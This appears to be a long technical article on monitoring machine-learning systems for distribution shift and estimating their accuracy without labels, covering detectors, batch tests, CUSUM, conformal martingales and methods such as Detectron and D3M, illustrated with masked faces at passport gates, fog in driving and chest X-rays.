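A detector that estimates the density of the training data, p(x), and flags improbable inputs cannot tell which of those inputs are likely under the new distribution. Suppose the old inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and the new ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The inputs −2 and 2 are equally improbable under the old curve, so they get the same density score, but 2 is about 3,000 times as likely as −2 under the new curve. To tell them apart, a detector needs the ratio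 of the new density to the old, which it cannot estimate before new inputs arrive.

The researchers' most relevant point for masks is that developers train a model to give the same answer when only the appearance changes, so using its outputs to signal such changes works against that training. The researchers also found that teaching a network to be unsure about unusual images cut its accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes with a changed appearance.

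Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, responds to this argument and largely supports it. Across 19 settings, a simple classifier trained on labelled examples of both familiar and OOD inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87–1.00. No detector given only familiar inputs matched this performance. The network's responses contained the information needed to separate the two, but the familiar data didn't show where to find it.

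Balachandran also found that a detector for scanned documents scored memos as less unusual than ordinary documents, with an AUROC of 0.33, because its training data included memos. After retraining without memos, the AUROC was 0.91. Similarly, if an operator had refreshed the set of "normal" photos every week in spring 2020, masked faces would have entered the set, and the detector would soon have stopped flagging them, even if the matching software still failed on them.

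The scores can still be useful, although the argument of Li and colleagues rules out a guarantee. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the best method separated ordinary photos from very different ones with an AUROC of 0.96. Li and colleagues also accept that the scores sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks. A high score is worth investigating, but a low score is weak evidence that the model can handle the input.

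### What a good result means for one frame

Gabetni and colleagues also tested their own detector on ACDC, a set of driving images taken in normal conditions and in adverse ones, such as bad weather or poor light. The detector used features from the middle of DINOv2 and reached an AUROC of 82.83%. This means a randomly chosen adverse image gets a higher unfamiliarity score than a randomly chosen normal one about 83% of the time.

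A car has no second frame to compare with, so it must use a threshold. The published AUROC does not determine how often a threshold would work, but it allows a rough estimate if we assume that the scores of normal and adverse frames follow bell curves of equal width. Under that assumption, an AUROC of 0.8283 puts the centres of the curves 1.34 standard deviations apart.

| Normal frames wrongly flagged | Adverse frames caught |
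|---|---|
| 5% | 38% |
| 1% | 16% |
| 1 in 360,000 | 0.07% |

At one frame a second, the setting in the first row would produce 180 false flags per hour of driving in good conditions. The last row uses the limit set by the time budget for fog, one false alarm per 100 hours, and at that setting the detector would miss almost every adverse frame. A single frame is therefore far too little evidence for an alarm. Fog lasts for many frames, though, so a monitor can do much better by pooling their scores.

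The result also depends on training the detector, S-PUNA, on images that include bad weather such as fog, although nobody has to label them. S-PUNA starts with normal images and a pool of unlabelled ones, some of them shifted. It labels the pool images farthest from the normal ones as shifted and the closest as normal, extends both groups step by step to their neighbours, and then trains a small classifier on these labels.

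On ImageNet, the average AUROC was 0.98 when half of the pool was shifted and 0.92 when 5% was. The second result is still good, and it suggests that the method could be useful early in a shift, though not for the very first example. The test measured whether the detector recognised adverse conditions, not whether a driving system made mistakes in them.

### Checks built for a named problem

Engineers can build a detector for a problem they can name. For face photos, the international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 describes a unified quality score for how useful a photo is for recognition. It also describes component measures for individual properties, including sharpness, exposure, head angle, whether the eyes are open and whether something covers part of the face.

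OFIQ, an open-source program published by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, computes these measures on a scale from 0 to 100. Its mouth score falls as more of the mouth region is covered, so a normally worn mask should bring it close to 0. NIST runs a separate test of software that detects specific defects in face photos. Neither OFIQ nor the current edition of the standard existed in early 2020.

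Unlike a distance in feature space, such as a Mahalanobis distance of 25, a component measure can show what to fix. If the mouth is covered, the gate can either ask the traveller to lower the mask or send the photo to a model trained on masked faces. If every photo is blurred, staff should clean the lens.

But a defect in an image does not always cause a matching error. The best algorithm in the 2023 results wrongly rejected 0.60% of masked travellers, so a mask detector used alongside it would flag 1,000 masked people for every six wrongly rejected. With idemia-005, about 647 of the same 1,000 would have been wrongly rejected. The operator therefore has to know how well the matching software handles masks before using a count of masks to estimate errors. This dependence on the software may also explain why image-quality scores do not always predict matching failures.

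Camera obstruction checks follow the same principle. While a car is moving, the view through every part of the lens should change, so software can divide the image into patches and look for any that stay the same for several seconds. Mud on the lens produces such a patch, but a dark sky can too. The check may miss a thin film of condensation, because the blurred image still changes as the car moves. It may also miss fog outside the car for the same reason, so the designer would need another test for lost contrast or for the distance at which objects become visible.

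Each of these checks detects only the kinds of change its designers anticipated. Photos of football fans with painted faces might pass every component measure for a covered face and still be hard to match. Training a detector on examples does not remove this limit. When Gabetni and colleagues trained S-PUNA on one kind of altered photo and tested it on the others, the average AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.81, compared with 0.98 when the training examples included the kind of change it had to find. Training on corrupted photos worked worst for detecting other changes, and training on AI-generated photos worked best.

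Li and colleagues saw the same pattern when they gave a classifier of keyboards and porcupines an extra class for "anything else", with cups and skyscrapers as examples. The classifier then identified bottles and cans as belonging to neither original class, but failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to those classes.

Generic scores can cover some of these gaps. DisCoPatch, a detector trained on examples of altered images, reached an AUROC of 0.91 on the newly collected photos, compared with 0.58 for nearest-neighbour distance. On paintings and other renditions, nearest-neighbour distance did better, with 0.86 compared with 0.72 for DisCoPatch. It makes sense to use specific checks for masks, blur, darkness and blocked lenses, and a distance in feature space for changes nobody has listed.

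The false flags add up, however. Ten independent checks that each flag 1% of normal photos together flag 9.6% of them, or 96 travellers an hour at the gate that handles 1,000. To keep the total at 1%, each check can flag only about one normal photo in 1,000, which makes each less sensitive. An operator should therefore add a check only if it catches errors that the others miss.

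## Test the whole stream of inputs for a change

A batch of frames gives much stronger evidence of fog than a single frame. Random differences between frames mostly cancel out when their scores are averaged, but fog shifts all the scores in the same direction.

### Why pooling helps

The driving-image detector from Gabetni and colleagues has an AUROC of 0.83. If its scores for normal and adverse frames follow bell curves of equal width, adverse frames score on average 1.34 standard deviations above normal ones. The average of 25 independent scores has a standard error of 1/√25 = 0.2 standard deviations, so the average for 25 adverse frames lies 1.34 ÷ 0.2 = 6.7 standard errors above normal. At a threshold that only 1 in 360,000 normal results exceeds, testing frames one at a time detects 0.07% of adverse frames, while testing the average of 25 detects 98% of adverse batches.

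A better threshold would not make a single frame reliable. When half the inputs are shifted, the lowest possible error rate is (1 − TV)/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the shifted and unshifted distributions. For these bell curves, that is 25% for single frames and 0.04% for averages of 25 frames.

The gain is smaller if only some of the inputs have changed. If a tenth of them have changed, the average moves a tenth as far, and the monitor needs 100 times as many inputs, or 2,500, to reach the same 6.7 standard errors. In early March 2020, 5% of Americans wore masks. If that share of the inputs has changed, the monitor needs 10,000.

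The inputs must also be independent. Twenty-five frames from the same second of video are nearly identical. If every pair of scores has a correlation of 0.5, the 6.7 standard errors shrink to 1.9. Frames a second apart are less alike, but a car at 30 metres per second travels 750 metres while collecting 25 of them. A fleet could instead pool one frame from each of 25 cars on the same road, if they can share data quickly enough. Independence is easier to achieve at a gate, since each photo shows a different person and 25 travellers arrive in 90 seconds at 1,000 an hour.

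### Comparing two batches

A batch test compares a set of old inputs with a set of recent ones, without needing correct answers. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if both sets came from the same distribution. The operator raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a chosen level α, often 5%. Photos contain too many pixels to compare directly, so software first reduces each to a short list of numbers, such as the model's outputs or its features.

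The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares one number at a time. For each value z, it calculates the share of old scores at or below z and the share of new scores at or below z. Its statistic is the largest gap between them:

gap = max over z of |F_old(z) − F_new(z)|

Suppose 2% of 1,000 old similarity scores at a gate fall below 0.6, compared with 12% of 1,000 new ones, and the gap is no larger at any other score. This gap of 0.10 exceeds the limit of 0.061 for α = 5%, so the operator raises an alarm. With only 100 scores in each batch, the limit is 0.19, and the same gap could easily be chance.

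A classifier with ten classes has ten outputs to test. If the tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 40%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so a p-value must fall below 0.5% to raise an alarm. This keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, even if the outputs are related.

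Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) tests all the numbers together. It uses a kernel, a function that equals 1 for two identical inputs and approaches 0 as the inputs become less alike. The test has four steps.

1. Calculate the average kernel value between pairs of old inputs, between pairs of new inputs, and between an old input and a new one.
2. Calculate MMD² = (old–old average) + (new–new average) − 2 × (old–new average).
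3. Shuffle the old and new inputs together, split them at random into two groups and calculate MMD² again. Repeat this, say, 999 times.
4. Count the shuffles that gave a value at least as large as the original, add one, and divide by 1,000 to get the p-value.

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each batch and 0.4 between the two batches, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.4. If the two batches came from the same distribution, all three averages would be about equal and MMD² would be near zero. The number of pairs to compare grows with the square of the batch size, and two batches of 1,000 have about two million pairs.

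An engineer can also train a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones. It learns from half of each batch and sorts the other half. If nothing has changed, it should be right about half the time. Suppose it sorts 200 held-out photos, 100 of each kind, and gets 120 right. Guessing would get at least 120 right in only about 0.3% of tests. The engineer can then look at the photos that the classifier most confidently labels as new to see what changed. In April 2020, those photos would probably have shown masks.

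### From *Failing Loudly* to newer tests

In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared these tests on handwritten digits and the small photos of CIFAR-10. They simulated ten shifts, including added noise, rotated and zoomed images, and the removal of a tenth, half or all of the images of one class. They varied the share of affected images, used batches of 10 to 10,000 new images, and set α at 5%.

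The simplest approach, running Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests on the classifier's own output probabilities with the Bonferroni correction, did best overall. It detected the shift in 47% of cases with 100 new images and in 79% with 10,000. MMD worked best on features from an untrained image-compressing network, where it detected 43% of shifts with 100 images. With 1,000 images it detected 61%, compared with 70% for the simple tests. The classifier trained to tell old images from new ones detected only 21% with 100 images, probably because it had so few to learn from, and 67% with 10,000.

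The detection rate of the best method depended heavily on how many images had changed.

| Share of new images affected | 20 images | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 28% | 53% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 41% | 64% | 84% | 86% |

These are averages over mild and severe shifts. With 100 images, the method detected 82% of large shifts and 14% of small ones. The result is convenient for operators because they already have the model's outputs and need no extra network.

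Newer methods need fewer inputs. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them on shifts known to reduce accuracy, with α at 10%. The table gives detection rates for tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) and for a newly collected version of CIFAR-10.

| Method | Tissue images, 20 inputs | Tissue images, 50 inputs | New photos, 50 inputs |
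|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the model's outputs | 38% | 87% | 12% |
| Classifier trained to tell old from new | 59% | 59% | 4% |
| MMD with a learned kernel | 62% | 69% | 5% |
| Detectron | 100% | 96% | 83% |
| D3M | 93% | 99% | 74% |

On the new photos, the first three methods did no better than an alarm that goes off at random 10% of the time. Detectron and D3M check for disagreement between the deployed model and alternatives that fit the old data about as well, so they respond to likely errors more than to change in general. Detectron needs the original training data and must retrain a model during monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues' D3M avoids both, but its results are less stable. On a heart disease dataset with 20 inputs, its detection rate averaged 25%, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points between runs.

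The more often an operator repeats a batch test, the more false alarms it raises. An hourly test at α = 5% would raise about 36 in a 30-day month. Limiting them to one a month requires an α of about 0.14%, which makes each test less sensitive. Larger batches restore the sensitivity but take longer to fill. Rabanser and colleagues left tests for continuous streams to future work, although statisticians had been developing such tests since the 1950s.

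### CUSUM: a running total of the evidence

A sequential test lets the operator check for a change after every input. The best known is CUSUM (cumulative sum), which the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a running total, so many small signs of change can together trigger an alarm. An older method, the Shewhart chart, compares only the latest observation or batch with a limit.

The version that Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, describe starts the total W at zero and updates it after each observation x:

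W_new = max(0, W_old + ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x)))

Here f₀(x) is the probability of the observation before the change and f₁(x) is its probability after it. Observations that are more likely after the change increase the total, and others lower it. The monitor raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b.

Suppose a gate normally rejects 0.3% of travellers and the operator wants to detect a jump to 5%. For now, assume all the travellers are genuine.

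- A rejection adds ln(0.05 / 0.003) = 2.81.
- An acceptance subtracts 0.048, because ln(0.95 / 0.997) = −0.048.

In normal operation a rejection comes about once in 333 attempts, and 59 acceptances are enough to bring the total back to zero. After the jump, one comes every 20 attempts on average. The total then rises by an average of

0.05 × 2.81 − 0.95 × 0.048 = 0.095 per attempt.

This average is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, D, which measures how quickly observations show that f₁ has replaced f₀. The average detection delay is about b ÷ D, and the mean time between false alarms is at least e^b.

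| Threshold b | Average delay | Minimum mean time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 74 attempts | about 1,100 attempts |
| 14 | 148 attempts | about 1.2 million attempts |

At 1,000 attempts an hour, the lower threshold detects the jump in about four minutes but guarantees only about an hour between false alarms. The higher threshold takes nine minutes and guarantees 50 days, which meets the gate's limit of one false alarm a month. The desk can cope with a 5% rejection rate for two hours, so a nine-minute delay is well within its capacity. During that delay, the gate wrongly rejects about seven more people than usual.

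Doubling the threshold doubles the delay but squares the guaranteed interval between false alarms, so an operator can greatly reduce false alarms by accepting a short extra delay. The real intervals here are roughly 60 times the guaranteed ones, because a single rejection usually pushes the total well past the threshold.

No other test could do much better with the same data. If the mean time between false alarms must be at least γ, the delay cannot be much shorter than ln(γ) ÷ D when γ is large. Gary Lorden proved a limit of this kind and showed that CUSUM reaches it as γ grows. According to *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024), his early work on detecting changes came largely from collaborations with NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

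### Where the gate example is too simple

An operator has to choose in advance what size of jump the CUSUM is designed to detect. If the rejection rate rises to 30%, the CUSUM above raises an alarm after about 20 travellers. But its total climbs on average only when the rate exceeds about 1.7%, so if the rate rises only to 1%, the alarm may not come for a very long time. With the same threshold, a CUSUM designed for a jump to 1% would detect that jump after about 2,800 attempts, but it would take about 260 attempts instead of 148 to detect a jump to 5%. An operator who worries about both sizes of jump can run both versions.

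Impostors also slow detection. If the gate has 10,000 genuine attempts and 1,000 impostor attempts a day, it rejects nearly all the impostors even before appearances change. The change therefore raises its rejection rate only from 9.4% to 13.6% of all attempts, and the delay at threshold 14 is almost 1,500 attempts, compared with 148 without impostors. Few gates get that many impostors, but any steady source of rejections has the same effect, such as people putting the wrong passport on the reader. A CUSUM of rejections would also raise no alarm if masks in both photos increased false matches and reduced rejections.

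With ten gates in a row, the operator can add up rejections across the row or keep a separate total for each gate. A joint total is better for masks because it collects evidence ten times as fast. But if one camera breaks and its gate starts rejecting 5%, the rate for the whole row rises only to 0.77%, which is too small a change for the joint total to detect. Running both makes sense, but each attempt then counts in two totals, which roughly doubles the number of false alarms. Raising every threshold by 0.7 offsets this.

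The gate's rejections have only two possible values, so their probabilities are easy to write down, but an engineer who applies CUSUM to image features usually doesn't know f₁ and has to train a model to supply the score. Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, measured how much this slows detection when a language model starts making things up. With one false alarm per 100 tokens (pieces of words), the shortest delay theoretically possible was about 1.3 tokens. The best learned detectors took 11–13 tokens, and a CUSUM with badly fitting bell curves took 41. The learned score used less than a quarter of the information in the features. Most of its advantage over a simple linear score came from judging each token better, and only about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time.

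The 11–13 token delay is also an average over only the cases the detectors caught, which were fewer than a third. Itkin puts the delay at 56–66 tokens when counting the misses. A buyer who sees a short average delay in a vendor's report should ask what share of changes the average covers.

*KAISEN* (2026), which presents a tool for checking clinical risk models, tested three CUSUM thresholds in 48 runs. It declined to recommend a default because the right choice depends on a false alarm rate that each hospital must set beforehand, using its own patients' data. In one group of patients, the strictest threshold produced no false alarms, but the paper warns that such a monitor may react so late that a degraded model keeps scoring patients.

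CUSUM can also track the share of cancers that a model finds, although this requires confirmed diagnoses. *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used it this way, with few false alarms and a short delay. A review, *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), describes a study that ran CUSUM on the MMD between batches of COVID-19 audio recordings. This needs no diagnoses and can detect a slow drift that no single batch would reveal.

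### Betting that something has changed

CUSUM's guarantee depends on knowing how observations behave before the change. Conformal test martingales don't require this knowledge. They assume only that the inputs are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) explains these martingales as a betting game.

The monitor gives each input a strangeness score, such as its distance from the nearest training example. It then calculates the conformal p-value, which is the share of inputs, counting the old ones and the new one, that score at least as high as the new one, with ties broken at random. If nothing has changed, the p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If masks have made the inputs stranger, small values become more common.

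A bettor starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the p-values will be small. After each input, the money is multiplied by 1.5 − p, so a p-value of 0.1 turns 1 unit into 1.4 and a p-value of 0.9 turns it into 0.6. When nothing has changed, the factor averages 1, so the bet is fair. The probability that the money ever reaches c is then at most 1/c, however long the betting continues, so an operator who raises an alarm at 100 units has at most a 1% chance of ever raising a false one. If every new input is stranger than all the old ones, the money grows by about half each time and passes 100 units after 12 inputs.

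Betting the same way all the time typically loses money over many ordinary inputs, even though the average factor is 1. After 1,000 of them, almost nothing is left to bet with when masks arrive. Prinster and colleagues therefore spread the money over bets on small values, bets on large values and no bet at all, and move it between them. They also use the Shiryaev-Roberts procedure, a variant that adds up the gains since every possible starting time. It guarantees that the mean time to a false alarm is at least c inputs, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising one.

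An ordinary martingale raises an alarm at any change, including a harmless one. WATCH is meant to avoid this by running two martingales. One tests only the inputs. When it raises an alarm, the system starts estimating the density ratio between new and old inputs and uses it to reweight the old scores. The main martingale then tests whether the reweighted scores explain the model's errors, and raises an alarm only if they don't. Prinster and colleagues interpret alarms from both martingales as a covariate shift too extreme to correct, and an alarm from only the main one as a concept shift, in which the correct answers have changed.

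The researchers ran a test on medical spending data in which they changed the mix of patients after the 500th of 3,000 cases, without making the predictions less reliable. The ordinary martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, but the weighted one did not. On photos from CIFAR-10, the weighted version raised no alarm when images were slightly brightened, but did when most images were heavily brightened.

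Prinster and colleagues also compared how quickly the weighted martingale and methods that track the model's errors directly detect a change. When the correct answers changed, the weighted martingale needed 116–190 cases on average to detect it, depending on the dataset, while the error-tracking test with the same limit on ever raising a false alarm needed about 475–813. The advantage was much smaller over methods that limit only the average time between false alarms. In those comparisons, the weighted martingale needed 102 cases against 111, 156 against 154 and 143 against 193.

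WATCH would be difficult to use at a gate, mainly because its main martingale needs the correct answer after each prediction. Without it, only the martingale that monitors the inputs can run. Masks would also make the density ratio hard to estimate, since the old photos contain almost no masks. The weighted theory also requires that a new input not depend on the order of earlier ones, which is false for consecutive video frames. Earlier versions of the paper omitted this condition. The researchers found the omission while reviewing the theory with Claude Opus 5, an AI model from Anthropic, and report that their experiments are unaffected.

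### A change need not be harmful

The main objection to all these tests is that they detect any change, harmful or not. Their guarantees limit alarms only when nothing has changed, so a harmless change can trigger an alarm that is statistically correct but that the operator would consider false.

Tests can detect changes that don't make a classifier less accurate. Rabanser and colleagues split a collection of object photos by viewing angle and trained a classifier on photos of one side of the objects. Their tests correctly detected that photos of the other side were different, but the classifier was just as accurate on them. The tests even detected a difference between the standard training and test sets of handwritten digits, which researchers had treated as interchangeable. Many of the sixes leaned slightly more to the right in one set, which did no harm.

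Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, tested a shift that could not do harm. They changed the internal features of two chest X-ray classifiers only in directions that the final layer ignores, so every output stayed the same. An MMD test on the features raised an alarm in all six trials, while an MMD test on the outputs raised none. When they altered the images themselves, for example by blurring or darkening them, the feature test raised an alarm in 97% of cases and the output test in 52%.

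The output test can also catch changes that the feature test misses. The researchers shifted the outputs of two other networks by a fixed amount, which made the predicted probabilities less accurate. The output test caught all four of the larger changes, and the feature test caught none. An operator who can run only one test should probably test the outputs, because a change that doesn't affect the outputs cannot cause errors. An alarm from either test is only a reason to check accuracy.

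Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used the COVID-19 pandemic as a natural experiment in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. In March 2020, X-rays with the typical signs of COVID-19 became common and visits for other illnesses fell. The researchers used MMD to compare 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both image features and the outputs of a model that detects 14 findings.

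The test detected the arrival of COVID-19, after a delay, and the end of the first wave. But the model's accuracy, measured by AUROC averaged over the findings, stayed about the same throughout. A hospital that had switched the model off when the test raised an alarm would have lost a tool that was apparently still working.

That conclusion has limits. The correct answers came from software that reads radiologists' reports, and its errors may have changed during the pandemic. The 14 findings did not include COVID-19 itself, so a stable AUROC doesn't show the model could recognise the new disease. Averages can also hide changes. When the researchers simulated a shift towards patients from one hospital site, average scores changed by less than 3%, while scores for individual findings changed more.

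The alarm was not very reliable either. The researchers repeated the test over time at α = 5% without correcting for the number of tests, so some low p-values could be due to chance. In simulations with 500 images, the test raised no alarm even when half of the new batch came only from men and the other half had the usual mix. With 4,000 images, it raised an alarm once the men-only share reached 40%. An extra 5% of patients aged 18–35 was enough to trigger an alarm, but for patients aged 65 or over it took an extra 30%. A small clinic may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays, which is too long to catch a change that arrives within weeks.

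Kore and colleagues still recommend such tests, mainly for when correct answers are slow or expensive to get. A hospital that cannot afford weekly expert checks of its images can have experts check them after an alarm. This is reasonable because an unnecessary check costs much less than an unnecessary shutdown.

The choice of old images also affects which changes the test detects. Kore and colleagues moved both batches forward in time, with a 30-day gap between them, which may be why their test reacted to the start and the end of the wave. Such a test stops detecting a change once both batches contain it, as does a detector whose set of normal photos is refreshed too often. An operator should therefore also keep a fixed reference batch from the period when someone last measured the model's accuracy.

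## Estimate accuracy when no correct answers arrive

A test on the input stream can show that travellers' photos have changed, but the operator of a gate needs to know how many people the gate now gets wrong. Because the correct answers may arrive late or never, several methods estimate the error rate from old inputs with known answers and new inputs without them. Each method adds an assumption about the change that the operator cannot confirm from the new inputs.

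### Why the inputs alone are not enough

Two hypothetical airports have gates that receive exactly the same photos in April 2020. Both gates reject the same 300 of 1,000 people, all of them masked, and everyone they admit is genuine. The 300 are the real passport holders at airport A and impostors at airport B, so the error rate is 30% at A and 0% at B. The old photos show only bare faces and fit both airports equally well. A method that uses only the old data and the new photos must give both airports the same estimate, so it is off by at least 15 percentage points at one of them. Airport B is implausible, but we know that from how travellers behave, not from the photos.

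Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that nobody can determine the accuracy of an arbitrary classifier on new inputs unless the assumptions about the shift also determine how likely each answer is for each input. This holds even with unlimited old data and unlimited new inputs. For example, two classifiers might differ only on masked pairs, where one always answers "same person" and the other always answers "different people". Anyone who knew the accuracy of both could work out how many masked pairs show the same person. Estimating accuracy for every possible classifier is therefore as hard as learning the correct answers.

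Knowing that only a few changes are possible is not enough to determine the error rate. Suppose every 1,000 attempts at a gate used to include 900 by genuine travellers and 100 by impostors, and the gate rejected 135 of the 1,000. Now it rejects 305 of every 1,000, and the operator knows nothing else.

| What changed | Genuine travellers rejected | Impostors admitted | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
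| Nothing (old data) | 45 | 10 | 5.5% |
| Low scores became more common, but a third of them still come from genuine pairs (covariate shift) | 102 | 8 | 11.0% |
| Impostors rose from 100 to 300 (label shift) | 35 | 30 | 6.5% |
| Masks lowered the scores of genuine travellers | 215 | 10 | 22.5% |

In the photo example, the last row is also a covariate shift, but a low score no longer means what it did before. Garg and colleagues use a similar pair of cases to show that a method that is correct under covariate shift is wrong under label shift, and vice versa. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows the mix of answers and the inputs to change together, but only if few input features change.

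### Reweight the old errors

Importance weighting counts old errors more heavily where similar inputs have become more common. It assumes covariate shift and cannot correct for masks if the old data contain no masked faces. If a gate wrongly rejected 0.3% of bare-faced travellers, the estimate may still be about 0.3% on the day half of all travellers put on masks.

One practical version compares new and old photos by the model's confidence instead of by the whole image, so masked faces have old counterparts. Suppose 90% of the old answers had high confidence and 1% of those were wrong, while 41% of the low-confidence answers were wrong. The old error rate was then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%. If low-confidence answers rise from 10% to 30% of the total, the estimated error rate becomes 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 41% = 13%.

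This calculation assumes that confident answers are as reliable for masked faces as for bare ones. If 10% of the confident answers are now wrong, the true error rate is 19.3%.

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) proposes a newer way to choose the weights. In tests with linear models where only a few input features changed, the method's power to detect a change in performance was 0.848, compared with about 0.14 for earlier methods. The earlier methods did worst when performance had changed a lot.

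### Count the low-confidence answers

Garg and colleagues introduced average thresholded confidence, which is simple enough to run on almost any classifier.

1. Measure the model's error rate on old inputs that it did not train on.
2. Give each of these inputs a confidence score, such as the highest class probability.
3. Choose a cut-off t so that the share of old inputs scoring below t equals the error rate.
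4. Report the share of new inputs scoring below t as the new error rate.

For example, a model gets 500 of 10,000 old photos wrong, an error rate of 5%. The cut-off is set at 0.62 because exactly 500 of its answers on those photos have a confidence score below that. If 2,200 of 10,000 new photos score below 0.62, the method predicts an error rate of 22%.

Some of those 2,200 answers may be right. The estimate is exact whenever as many right answers fall below the cut-off as wrong answers fall above it, and the method assumes that this still holds after the shift. If 1,700 of the 2,200 are wrong, and so are 500 of the 7,800 more confident answers, the estimated error rate of 22% is correct. But if the model is overconfident on masks and gets 1,800 of those 7,800 wrong, with the same 1,700 errors below the cut-off, the true error rate is 35%.

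Garg and colleagues analysed a simple model in which the balance can fail, illustrated here with invented numbers. Each input contains reliable evidence, with a strength spread evenly between 0 and 10, and a misleading cue with a strength of 4. The classifier is wrong when the evidence is weaker than the cue, which happens for 40% of inputs. Its confidence is the size of the difference between the two strengths. With a cut-off of 2, inputs with evidence between 2 and 6 fall below the cut-off and are counted as errors, and these also make up 40% of inputs.

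If masks halve the evidence, so that it lies between 0 and 5, the classifier is wrong 80% of the time. The method predicts an error rate of 60%, because only the inputs with evidence between 2 and 5 score below the cut-off. It doesn't count inputs with evidence below 2 as errors, because the cue makes the classifier confident about them.

### How far off the estimates are

In Garg and colleagues' own tests, the better variant of thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on natural variants of ImageNet and by 3.9 points on corrupted CIFAR-10 photos. Its average errors were larger, at 6.6 to 18.3 points, when familiar classes contained kinds of object missing from the training data, such as new species. Masked faces may be closer to this harder test, since they too were missing from the training data.

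Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reran nine estimators on 18 image test settings in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*. They were not neutral, because they were proposing a competing method, FRAP. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates for some of the methods.

| Method | Average gap |
|---|---|
| Disagreement between two copies of the model | 14.9 points |
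| Importance weighting by confidence | 13.8 points |
| Average confidence | 12.3 points |
| Thresholded confidence | 8.5 points |
| FRAP | 6.5 points |

Li, Zhao and colleagues found that thresholded confidence misestimated accuracy by 12–13 points on natural variants of CIFAR-10, compared with about 3 in the original paper. They included models from several stages of training, which may explain part of the difference.

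FRAP averages the deployed model's predictions with those of an outside model, CLIP, giving more weight to the more confident model. It then measures how well the deployed model's predictions match that average. Replacing CLIP with random outputs raised the average gap only to 8.1 points, still slightly better than thresholded confidence, so CLIP's knowledge seems to explain only part of the result.

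Gaps of this size are too large for many monitoring tasks. If a gate is allowed to wrongly reject 1% of travellers, an estimate that is typically off by 7 points cannot show whether the rate has risen to 5%. The estimate could reveal a collapse like that of idemia-005, which rejected 65% of masked travellers, but only if the software's confidence also fell.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (2025) compared many such measures. The best generally combined confidence with dispersity, meaning how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. The most robust was the nuclear norm, a number that is high when predictions are both confident and varied. If a road classifier confidently labels every foggy image "lorry", its confidence looks normal but its dispersity drops. Dispersity probably helps less at a gate, where nearly all pairs are genuine, so one answer always dominates.

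### Look for models that disagree

If two models give different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. The simplest disagreement method trains the same network twice with different random settings and uses how often the copies disagree on new inputs as an estimate of the error rate. It assumes that the copies make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones, which may be why this method did worst in the comparison by Li, Zhao and colleagues. These researchers warn that agreement can even rise while the predictions are consistently wrong.

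Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022) presented Detectron in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*. It builds on Goldwasser and colleagues' Rejectron and trains new classifiers to match the deployed model on the old data but contradict it on as many new inputs as possible. For comparison, it also trains classifiers to contradict the model on a fresh batch of old inputs. If the model is easier to contradict on the new inputs, the old data no longer determine the correct answers for them, and Detectron raises an alarm.

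Matching the old data takes priority over contradicting the new data. With 20 new inputs, each contradiction scores 1/21 of a point and each match on an old input scores a full point, so contradicting all 20 scores less than one match. Given only ten tissue images from another hospital, Detectron detected the shift in 97% of trials, compared with 42% for the best earlier method.

### How D3M works

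D3M, from Nguyen and colleagues, avoids Detectron's retraining by sampling alternative answers from the deployed model itself.

1. Train the model so that its last layer produces a range of plausible scores for each class instead of a single score. The average prediction over that range is the model's answer.
2. Take a batch of old inputs that the model did not train on. The correct answers are not necessary.
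3. Sample many alternative sets of answers from the ranges, and calculate how often each set differs from the model's own answers. Record the largest share.
4. Repeat this with many old batches to learn how large that share normally gets.
5. After deployment, calculate the same number for each new batch, and raise an alarm if it is among the top α of the recorded values.

For example, suppose that in 90% of old batches of 50 photos, the set of answers most different from the model's differs on eight photos or fewer. If the most different set for a new batch differs on 15 photos, D3M with α = 10% raises an alarm.

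D3M needs little enough computation to run on a small device, and a vendor could supply it to an airport without sharing the training photos. But the vendor would have to build the model with the special last layer. Someone must also choose a temperature, which controls how widely the sampled answers vary. If the temperature is too high, D3M can catch every shift but also raise an alarm for every normal batch, so the operator should check the false alarm rate on separate old data.

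### What D3M's guarantees cover

Nguyen and colleagues prove their guarantees for an idealised version of D3M, which searches every model that fits the old data well instead of sampling a few. The proofs cover questions with two possible answers and assume that the rule for correct answers stays the same. Under those conditions, whenever accuracy falls, at least one of these models disagrees with the deployed one more often on new inputs than on old ones.

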